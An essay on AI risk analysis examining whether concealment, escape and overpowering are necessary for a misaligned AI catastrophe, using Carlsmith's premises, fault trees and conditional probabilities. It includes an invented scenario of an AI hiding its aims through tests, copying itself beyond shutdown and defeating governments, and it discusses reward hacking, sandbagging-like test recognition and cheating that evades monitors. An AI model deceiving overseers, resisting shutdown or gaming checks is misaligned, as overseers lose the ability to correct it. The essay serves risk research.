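# Which Steps of a Misaligned AI Takeover Are Necessary for Catastrophe

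## The takeover story and the catastrophe it leads to

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems come to control humanity's future against the wishes of the people who built them. Most discussion of it concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, describes the risk in half a line, saying that advanced AI "might be misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". Longer accounts include more steps, usually in the same order. The AI acquires the wrong goals, hides them from its overseers, escapes its developer's control, gathers strength and overpowers humanity. The result is a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

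In an invented example, an investment firm trains an AI to manage its clients' money and, during training, rewards it whenever the recorded value of the accounts goes up. The training produces a system that aims to increase that recorded value, whether or not the clients benefit. The system is capable enough to work out that its developers would retrain it if they noticed, so it invests honestly through every test. Once the firm deploys it, it copies itself to servers rented under a false name, where the firm cannot switch it off. Over some years the copies earn and steal money, hire people who do not know who employs them, and gain control of automated factories and weapons. Governments notice, try to shut the copies down, and fail. The copies then use the world's resources to protect and increase the recorded value of the accounts.

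In the takeover story, wrong goals give the AI a motive. An AI that merely makes mistakes causes accidents, which people can usually find and repair. Concealment explains why the developers use the system at all, and escape explains why they cannot switch it off later. Overpowering explains why everyone else also fails to stop it, despite having armies and a large head start. Concealment, escape and overpowering therefore all explain why nobody stopped the AI: people did not know, could not reach it, or fought it and lost. As a list of reasons, this looks less complete than it does as a story, because people also fail to stop harmful things that they know about and profit from, or to which they have given authority.

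### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of the current takeover story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a long period in which automation spreads and mostly works. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a military drone kills civilians. Investigators blame the controlling AI's poor judgement, engineers respond with smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests an early general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the system can affect. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, but after the researchers let it out, it turns against them.

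In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that a weak agent does better by trading and cooperating than by fighting, and that its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. Past some level of capability, it can take what it wants and resist its operators. According to a reader's 2020 summary, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes the same change as a sequence of phases. The AI first improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, then prepares in secret, and then acts openly because it no longer needs to hide.

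This thought experiment establishes a limit on testing, because we would expect good behaviour in the sandbox both from an AI with good goals and from one with bad goals that is waiting to act on them. It cannot show that any real system would behave this way.

Bostrom's own version requires fewer steps than the story that grew out of it. In the sandbox passage, the researchers release the AI themselves because it did well in tests, so it doesn't have to break out. Concealment is optional as well, even though this text is the one most often cited for the AI that schemes in secret. Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is to be helpful and make money, which is roughly what the sponsor intended, so the AI behaves well and has nothing to hide. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the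 pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better. If by then it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it, it can act at once. It has a reason to hide the idea for a while only if it lacks that lead.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Seven years later, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) stated the worry more exactly by breaking the argument into six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, limited it to what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems.

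An advanced system, in this sense, outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion. It need not be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a planner, unlike a thermostat. Strategic awareness means that the model covers the real world well enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo lacks it because it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

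In plain words, the premises for the period up to 2070 are these:

1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do meet such situations, and seek power in unintended ways on a large scale, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
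5. This power-seeking grows, across all the systems involved, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The first two premises were forecasts in 2021, but AI progress since then means they nearly describe the present. Agents that plan and carry out long technical tasks are already on the market, and the American think tank RAND observes that businesses and governments are adopting them. Whether the argument holds now depends mainly on the other four premises, and three of those depend on what Carlsmith means by power-seeking.

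Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that loses money because it misjudged a share price is therefore not misaligned. He compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid which, in certain storms, supplies one town and leaves another dark. The harm may be serious, but the example does not involve the system acquiring more computers or resisting the engineers who come to correct it. Misaligned power-seeking means active efforts by an AI to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. Power here means whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of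 goal, such as money, computing capacity and influence over people.

Carlsmith puts power-seeking at the centre because a system that seeks power will resist people's attempts to correct it. A misaligned system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when someone takes that power away. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a system before the harm reached an existential scale.

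The link from bad objectives to power-seeking is called instrumental convergence. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a strategically aware planner with a problematic objective will by default have reason to seek it. Carlsmith illustrates this on a small scale with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The AIs were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps because whoever controlled them tended to win. He gives this example limited weight because the world was simple and the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour. He also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false, because training might produce systems that plan towards bad objectives but never consider plans for gaining power.

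### Where the two accounts differ

Carlsmith's premises do not include concealment or escape, two of the most familiar steps in the story. He discusses deception at some length, but as one reason developers might trust a system they should not. The third premise requires only that a dangerous system look attractive enough to deploy, and it can also look attractive because it is very useful or because developers face pressure from a competitor. Carlsmith calls an AI that gets out of its training environment a case of "unintentional deployment" and treats it as a side possibility, while in his main argument people deploy the system on purpose.

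Disempowerment is a premise on which the whole argument depends. It is a condition in which people have lost their influence over the future. Overpowering, an event in which AI systems defeat human resistance, is one way to reach that condition. Carlsmith notes that a system's main route to power could be largely peaceful, through selling valuable goods and services. He also drops two features that often accompany Bostrom's version, a single dominant AI and a sudden explosion in its abilities. Many misaligned systems of similar strength, competing with one another, would be enough for disempowerment if humans ended up with no share of the power.

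The absence of concealment and escape from Carlsmith's list does not show that a catastrophe can happen without them. His premises are together sufficient for the conclusion, but such a list can leave open how each premise comes true. Hiding might, for example, be the only realistic way for a dangerous system to look attractive to deploy. A step can also be on the list without being necessary. Carlsmith says that AI power-seeking could cause an existential catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. His overall estimate, about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later, therefore covers only one family of routes to catastrophe.

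### Three endpoints

The word "catastrophe" also needs fixing. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith takes an existential catastrophe to be an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. That is broader than everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that the phrase can cover:

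- **Extinction:** no living member of the human species remains.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people may be alive and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

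The outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A collapse that lasts for centuries is not irreversible if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, through the gradual delegation of decisions to AI. Some readers will object to calling it a catastrophe if humanity is prosperous but powerless. Carlsmith answers that sharing power with AI systems might one day be right, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them by machines they have lost control of.

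Whether a step is necessary can depend on the outcome one has in mind, as a RAND study of human extinction illustrates. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team asked whether an AI trying to exterminate humanity could succeed through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, and found that it would be very hard. The team judged that even launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if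 the AI could get them manufactured without international monitors noticing.

The team concluded from this that an AI would need to do all four of these things: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without human labour after the society that supported it had gone.

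Most of the steps on the list are unnecessary if the catastrophe is something other than extinction. A nuclear war that the survivors could never recover from would be an irreversible collapse, and the AI that started it would not have to outlast them. An AI that left everyone alive but permanently without influence would not need to reach isolated villages, protect secret gas production, or have extinction as an objective. It could go on depending on human workers, as rulers generally have.

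The requirement can be challenged even for extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such risks, replied that an AI already in control would have billions of years to cause extinction. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. The reply assumes that humans would never regain control, which needs a separate argument. If the assumption holds, Vermeer's condition about hiding applies only when the killing begins while people can still prevent it, not when they have already been disempowered.

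Disempowerment therefore has to count as a catastrophe in its own right. For each of the steps of concealment, escape and overpowering, is there a complete scenario in which misaligned AI causes extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment without that step? If so, what has to happen instead, and how much does that scenario add to the total probability of catastrophe? Which conditions does every such scenario require?

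## What "necessary" means and how it changes the probability

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that several pathways lead to catastrophe and that each could be sufficient by itself. Critics often object that a takeover needs too many things to go wrong. They say the AI has to break out of containment, become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone detects it, and that there is no catastrophe if any one of these fails. Sotala's answer is that an AI might gain the freedom to act without escaping, because its owners might release it to run their company, and knowing how to contain an AI doesn't prevent that.

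The objection may be right about a single story and still be wrong about the risk as a whole, because a step can be necessary for one route to catastrophe without being necessary for every route. In the story of the investment firm, the AI had to behave honestly through every test because its developers would otherwise have retrained it, so concealment was necessary for that route. But another firm might have seen the system cheat and kept using it because it made money.

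A step is strictly necessary if no catastrophe of the kind in question can happen without it. It is necessary in practice if such a catastrophe could happen without it, but nearly all of the probability lies in routes that include it. For example, oxygen is strictly necessary for a house fire. Something that people brought into the house, such as wiring, a stove or a candle, is necessary in practice, because lightning starts few house fires. A dropped cigarette is necessary for only one kind of house fire.

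A conditional probability can express these differences as a number. P(step | catastrophe) is the probability that the step occurred, given that the catastrophe did:

P(step | catastrophe) = P(step and catastrophe) ÷ P(catastrophe)

A step's necessity is measured by the share of possible catastrophic futures that contain it, with each future weighted by its probability. This share is 1 for a strictly necessary step and close to 1 for a step that is necessary in practice, though there is no natural cutoff for "close".

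This measure differs from P(catastrophe | step), which is about how dangerous the step is. Every house fire involves oxygen, but almost no house that contains oxygen burns down. Similarly, evidence that a scheming AI would be very dangerous does not show that a catastrophe requires one. The measure also counts futures in which the step happened but made no difference, such as one where an AI hid its aims from people who would have used it anyway.

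### AND gates and OR gates

Fault tree analysis is a standard engineering method for diagramming which failures an accident requires. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its large-scale use to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The analysis starts from an unwanted "top event", such as damage to a reactor's core, and works down to the component failures, human errors and outside events that could produce it. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

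Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and overheats only if both stop (an AND gate). Each pump stops if its own valve sticks or if the building loses power (an OR gate). The reactor can then overheat in two minimal ways, through a power cut or through two stuck valves. Engineers call these combinations minimal cut sets, and they correspond to routes with no superfluous steps. A strictly necessary event must belong to every minimal cut set. No single event in this reactor does, although a power cut alone is enough to cause the accident.

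Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI. They restricted it to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI creates a more intelligent AI, which creates a still more intelligent one, until the result far exceeds humans in all respects. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Superintelligence is possible by this process.
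- Someone builds the "seed" AI that starts it.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The model also has OR gates below these six conditions. Containment of the superintelligence can fail because the AI escapes or because it was never contained. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might be unable to contain it, might believe that containment wouldn't work, or might want the AI to gain the advantage. In their model, failed containment is therefore necessary but escape is not. Concealment isn't one of the six conditions either, and appears only as a means of escape, such as when an AI pretends to malfunction so that someone temporarily disables its containment.

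The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities fed into it. Suppose developers build four safety measures into an AI, each with an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one working measure is enough for safety, all four must fail to cause disaster (an AND gate), and the chance of that is about 6%. If safety requires all four, a single failure is enough (an OR gate), and the chance of disaster is about 94%. Barrett and Baum did not know which case applied to some of the measures meant to keep an AI's goals safe, so they labelled those gates "AND/OR?" and proposed assigning a probability to each possibility. Their account of containment is also inconsistent. They write that it fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then explain that the AI must both become superintelligent and go uncontained, which describes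 an AND gate.

Barrett and Baum's six conditions are also necessary only for the kind of catastrophe in their tree. They assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself catastrophic. If permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, the tree gains a new branch under an OR gate at the top, and a catastrophe no longer requires the AI to do anything else terrible. Superintelligence may not be necessary either. Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI would need only the abilities a takeover requires, which might include biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and could be unimpressive at everything else.

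Sotala then builds scenarios by combining alternatives: one AI or many, a sudden gain in ability or a slow shift of power, escape or release. The classic takeover is one combination. In another, a company's strategic adviser AI never leaves its confinement, but the company follows its advice until it dominates the world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also maps sudden and gradual loss of control as separate pathways. Lists like these show that some imaginable route lacks a given step, but not that the total risk is high, since a hundred routes can add up to very little if each is improbable enough.

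EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the basic rule for both kinds of gate. If a disaster requires several conditions together, it is at most as probable as the least probable of them. If any one of several conditions would cause it, it is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Real disasters can mix the two, as when either C alone or A and B together would cause one.

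### Carlsmith's multiplication

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities into their tree, and Jackson and colleagues report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Carlsmith's 2021 report is an exception. He gave each of his six premises a probability for the period up to 2070, on the assumption that the earlier premises were true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
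|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
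| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though the premises depend on one another, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, Carlsmith gives large-scale damage a 65% chance in a world where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy and safe ones are hard to make. His next estimate is lower, at 40%, because he sees a great difference between a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. People might still respond effectively after damage on that scale.

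The total is very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which includes his later estimate of above 10%. The total also depends on what has already happened. If we grant the first two premises, his other four probabilities from 2021 multiply to about 10%.

Carlsmith calls estimates of this kind lower bounds because a catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points to cover all such cases, though he admits that the adjustment is "especially unprincipled".

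That small addition gives a rough estimate of how necessary his premises are. If the full list accounts for about 5 points out of a total of 6 or 7, then all six premises hold in roughly 70% to 85% of the catastrophes he counts, and each premise holds in at least that share. So he treats none of them as strictly necessary but all of them as fairly close to necessary in practice, and he writes that he would be "a *lot* less worried" if one turned out to be false. His total excludes catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, so these shares don't apply to them.

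*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) divides the problem the other way round, listing things that must go right for humanity to survive. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment in time. The leading organisations must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under heavy pressure. Governments must not get in the way of a good outcome. Nate Soares, the AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, thinks that failure at almost any of these points would be enough to cause ruin, and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

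If survival requires three successes, any one failure is enough for ruin, so a person with consistent beliefs would reach the same probability of ruin whichever way they divided the problem. In practice, people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so multiplying tends to lower their estimate for whichever outcome they divided into steps. Soares accepts part of this criticism because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of his problems is more likely to solve the others, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of the separate chances.

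His list doesn't remove any steps from the takeover story, though. A reader called titotal objected in a comment that So8res's post assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Overpowering humanity is still a step in the argument, with a probability close to 1. To show that a step is unnecessary, one has to describe what happens without it.

### What happens when a step is missing

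The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a misaligned AI system comes into use. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that it conceals its aims. A system that has concealed its aims has a 0.5 chance of escaping, and one that has escaped has a 0.3 chance of overpowering humanity. The probability of the whole story is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

Now suppose someone argues convincingly that concealment isn't necessary. It is tempting to cross out the 0.4 and multiply what is left:

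0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 7.5%

The argument showed only that a catastrophe without concealment is possible. The 7.5% figure, which is more than double the earlier estimate, depends on a much stronger assumption, that systems which hide nothing are just as likely to go on to escape and overpower humanity as systems which hide everything. They would usually be less likely to, because people who can see that a system is misaligned may switch it off.

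The correct method keeps the original 3% and adds a second branch for the systems that don't conceal their aims. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that people always discover misalignment when the AI doesn't hide it. The chance that a misaligned system is overt is then 0.6. This branch also needs an event that the original story did not contain, namely that people keep using the system despite what they know. Give that a probability of 0.2, and leave the chances of escape and overpowering as they were:

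0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.009, or 0.9%

The two branches cannot both happen to the same system, so their probabilities add up to 3.9%. Concealment is present in 3 of those 3.9 points, so P(concealment | catastrophe) is about 77%. Concealment isn't strictly necessary in this example, and 77% is rather low for calling it necessary in practice. Even so, the total has risen by less than a percentage point.

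Most of this depends on how people react to a system they know to be misaligned:

| Chance that people keep using an overtly misaligned system | Added by the overt branch | Total risk | Share of catastrophes with concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% | 5.25% | 57% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 7.5% | 40% |

If people always stop using an overtly misaligned system, concealment is strictly necessary. If they never do, the total is 7.5%, and only in this case does crossing out the concealment step give the right answer. Concealment then occurs in 40% of catastrophes, the same rate as among misaligned systems in general, so it has no effect on the outcome.

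The later steps might also change. People who keep using a system they distrust would probably watch it more closely and prepare for trouble. If that halved both the chance of escape and the chance of overpowering, the overt branch would add only about 0.2 points, and 93% of catastrophes would involve concealment. The total would rise instead if some systems could cause a catastrophe without escaping.

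These are ordinary cases of dependence between events, which risk analysts have tools to handle. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect the probability of which others. Jackson and colleagues count its explicit treatment of these dependencies among its main advantages for AI risk. But a Bayesian network requires many probabilities, and experts find it hard to estimate them reliably.

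In the same example, preventing concealment would remove less than 77% of the risk. If a perfect test revealed the aims of every AI system, the systems that would have hidden their aims would become overt, and people would still use a fifth of them. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.5%, so the test would remove about 62% of the original 3.9%. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of its own pathway, but that any claim about the overall risk requires examining the alternative routes. They also warn against multiplying one universal list of factors, since different factors matter on different pathways.

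One inequality holds whatever the numbers are. Let A be the use of a misaligned system, B concealment and C catastrophe. Then:

P(A and C) = P(A and B and C) + P(A and C without B)

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving a step out of a story never makes the story less probable. The increase in probability may be small, though, because without B, C may be much less likely or may require some further event, such as people being willing to keep using the system.

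Carlsmith allowed for this when he rewrote his argument with only three premises, dropping the one about strong incentives to build APS systems. The next premise is that dangerous systems would be much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive to deploy. He lowered its probability from 40% to 35%, because fewer dangerous systems would look worth deploying without strong incentives. He had put the chance of strong incentives at 80%, so these figures imply a probability of only about 15% for that premise if the incentives are weak.

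## Whether a misaligned AI has to hide its aims

In the invented four-step example, people always discovered misalignment when the AI did not hide it. Real developers are much less reliable at detecting it. An AI may do nothing to hide its unintended aims, and they can still go unnoticed because nobody looked in the right place. If this happens often, a misaligned system can come into wide use without deceiving anyone and without anyone knowingly tolerating a dangerous system.

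### Concealment and ignorance

An AI conceals its aims or conduct when it deliberately hides them from the people who oversee it. To do so, it must have some idea of what they would object to. Overseers can also be ignorant of an AI's aims or conduct for other reasons.

Often the tests never included the inputs on which the system fails. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a learning program that researchers had rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Its behaviour looked perfect as long as the coin stayed there. The program wasn't hiding anything, and it had no concept of being tested.

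People may also be unable to judge an AI's work. A client who can't read code can't tell whether a million lines of it are sound, and an expert may not have time to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns that "cheating" by AI could mislead users where success is hard to verify. It uses the term for conduct such as hard-coding the answers to programming tasks, and doesn't necessarily mean that the AI intends to deceive.

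Training can stop the behaviour that reveals a bad aim without changing the aim. Suppose the investment firm notices its AI inflating the accounts at the end of each quarter, and penalises this until the AI stops. The AI may now care about the clients, or it may still aim for a high recorded value and have learned only that inflating it at the end of a quarter is penalised.

Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes break-ins by its models that the company found only by scanning old transcripts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites this as an objection to the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model.

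The line between concealment and ignorance is sometimes unclear. Carlsmith retells a case in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and keep replicating outside it. When Ofria randomised the test inputs to make the test harder to recognise, they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some passed by chance. The organisms could not intend anything, though from outside their behaviour looks like a treacherous turn. Deleting those that failed the test was enough to produce organisms that behaved well only while being tested.

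The distinction matters because more testing reveals some misaligned aims but may miss others. Moving the coin would have exposed the first program's aim at once, but an AI that is trying to pass may recognise the new test too and behave well on it.

### The argument that concealment is necessary

The argument for treating concealment as a required step is that a visibly misaligned system is not much use, so nobody would deploy it. If somebody did, people would soon see the trouble and correct it. On this view, only a system that hides its misalignment can stay in use long enough to cause a catastrophe.

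Carlsmith accepts much of this. He writes that if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect them to have trouble making profitable robots, rather than expect lots of robots killing people's cats. Failures are also expensive. The 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He concludes that people will not deliberately deploy a misaligned system that is obviously useless, and that even reckless developers are likely to test a system extensively before deploying it.

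A system can be both useful and misaligned. According to Carlsmith, the decision to deploy a system depends on what the decision-makers believe about it and what advantages and disadvantages they expect from deploying it. Their beliefs depend on how hard they looked for problems, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble real use, how much experience they have with such problems, how well they reason, and whether the AI manipulated the tests. Deception is therefore only one of several reasons they might misjudge the system.

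A company may deploy an AI system without being convinced that it is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects to earn $100 million if the system is aligned and lose $1 billion if it is not. Deployment pays on average if the company puts the chance of misalignment below about 9%. If other people would bear most of the damage and the company would lose only $200 million, deployment pays up to a chance of about 33%. Carlsmith makes the same point about decision-makers who don't bear all the harm their choices could do to society. He adds that the number of developers matters, since only a few need to be overconfident or careless for a misaligned system to be deployed. A company that accepts a high enough chance of misalignment is close to knowingly using a misaligned system.

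Some recent evidence supports the claim that people will correct visible misalignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to train bad behaviour out of other models. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and checked its progress on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Correction may therefore be getting easier for failures that someone has already described and learned to measure, but the result is little evidence about failures that nobody has noticed.

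Correction can also make the remaining misbehaviour harder to see. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If an automated monitor deducts points when it detects cheating, honest attempts and undetected cheating both keep their scores. Training therefore favours whichever kind of cheating the monitor misses, much as Ofria's test favoured organisms that paused for it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and tests a possible solution. The method confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. In the paper's experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed, though the models were small and the monitors simple.

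*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better aims would lower the rate of detected cheating, but so would cheating that testers find harder to recognise. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about why the models behave well.

### Failing where nobody tested

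Even if developers correct every problem they see, a system that behaves well in testing may still seek power in unintended ways once it is in use. Carlsmith calls the situations in which a system would do this "bad inputs". Some may come up during testing and others only in use. Developers can't copy the conditions of use exactly, partly because the world changes and partly because a deployed system has real influence, which a system under test generally lacks. A system may also gain knowledge and abilities after its release.

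Carlsmith imagines scientists who create chimpanzees far more intelligent than people. In a laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines and clean energy technology in return for food and entertainment. They do not care about being helpful and would seize power given certain opportunities, but in the laboratory cooperation is the best way to get what they want. People then use them more and more widely, because a government facing a pandemic wants the vaccine. Eventually, some of the chimpanzees are in a position to get more of what they want by taking power than by cooperating. They need not have lied to anyone in the laboratory, because while there they could have truthfully said that they were not planning to take over.

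In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs from misalignment that appears only under narrower conditions, which testing could plausibly miss. thezvi doubts that the second kind is much less dangerous, because the AI might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it or when it has a chance to gain a great deal, which is when people would most want it to behave well.

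A misaligned system can therefore be deployed without concealment if the inputs that make it misbehave were never tested. This does less to explain why nobody stops it afterwards. Like Bostrom's AI that wanted to please its sponsor, a system that turns against people while they can still stop it has a reason to start hiding its aims at that point. A catastrophe could still happen without any concealment if the AI's first bad input arrives when it is already too powerful to stop, or if many systems each do a little harm and people don't connect the incidents until the total is very large. Carlsmith allows for the second case, in which uncoordinated misbehaviour by many systems adds up to a catastrophe that no single deployment caused.

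In the earlier example with invented numbers, concealment accounted for a 3% risk, and users always discovered the 60% of misaligned systems that hid nothing. Suppose instead that people discover only half of those systems before using them, and still use a fifth of the ones they discover. The discovered systems would add 0.45 percentage points of risk. If the undiscovered ones were as likely as the concealing ones to escape and overpower humanity, they would add another 2.25 points. The total risk would be 5.7%, and only about 53% of catastrophes would involve concealment.

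That overstates the undiscovered systems' chances, because an AI that makes no effort to hide will probably reveal itself when it tries to escape. If it were only a quarter as likely to get through the later steps, the total would be about 4% and concealment would be present in about 75% of catastrophes. The importance of concealment depends mainly on how long people remain unaware of an AI's aims once it starts doing harm. An AI that hides its aims can keep people unaware by responding to each new attempt to find out, whereas a gap in testing can close as soon as someone sees the failure and understands it.

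### Aims pursued in the open

An AI could also pursue unintended aims openly. The investment firm's AI might tell its managers that it cares about the recorded value of the accounts, argue that they should care about it too, and offer to work harder in return for a larger budget. People gain influence in similar ways when they campaign, bargain over pay or build up property. AI systems may also have moral arguments to make. Carlsmith points out that an AI seeking deployment would have an incentive to appeal to ethical concerns about how people treat it, whether or not those concerns were legitimate, and he expects that some would be.

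Being open about its aims is riskier for an AI than for a person, because a developer can retrain a model to change its aims, whereas an employer can dismiss an employee but can't change what the employee wants. Developers would have commercial reasons to retrain such a model. Few customers want software that lobbies them for its own interests, and a company that sold it could expect trouble with the press and regulators.

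The effects of that training are harder to predict. It might change the model's aims, as the developers want, or it might only stop the model from arguing for them in conversations like those used in training. The model might learn to influence people in ways too mild for anyone to penalize, or to wait until retraining is no longer possible. So training against open advocacy could make misaligned systems rarer but concealment more common among those that remain.

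I therefore expect open pursuit of unintended aims to be a small part of the risk as long as developers are watching and willing to retrain. Open pursuit is more plausible when people like the AI's aims or profit from them. It is also more plausible for a model that anyone can download, since the original developer can't retrain copies that other people are running.

### Reward-seeking models

Recent experiments show how a model can do well in testing for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader will reward. The grader may be a program that scores the model in training or a monitor that checks its behaviour in use. In one example, a model asked for a random odd number saw a stray note implying that the grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

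To measure this, the team trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set of documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The team then counted how often each copy used the style:

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it) − (rate of the style when the other authority favours it)

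A model that ignores both preferences has a gap near zero, and one that follows the grader's has a large positive gap. Without another authority whose preference conflicts with the grader's, a model might adopt the style only because the documents had made it more familiar.

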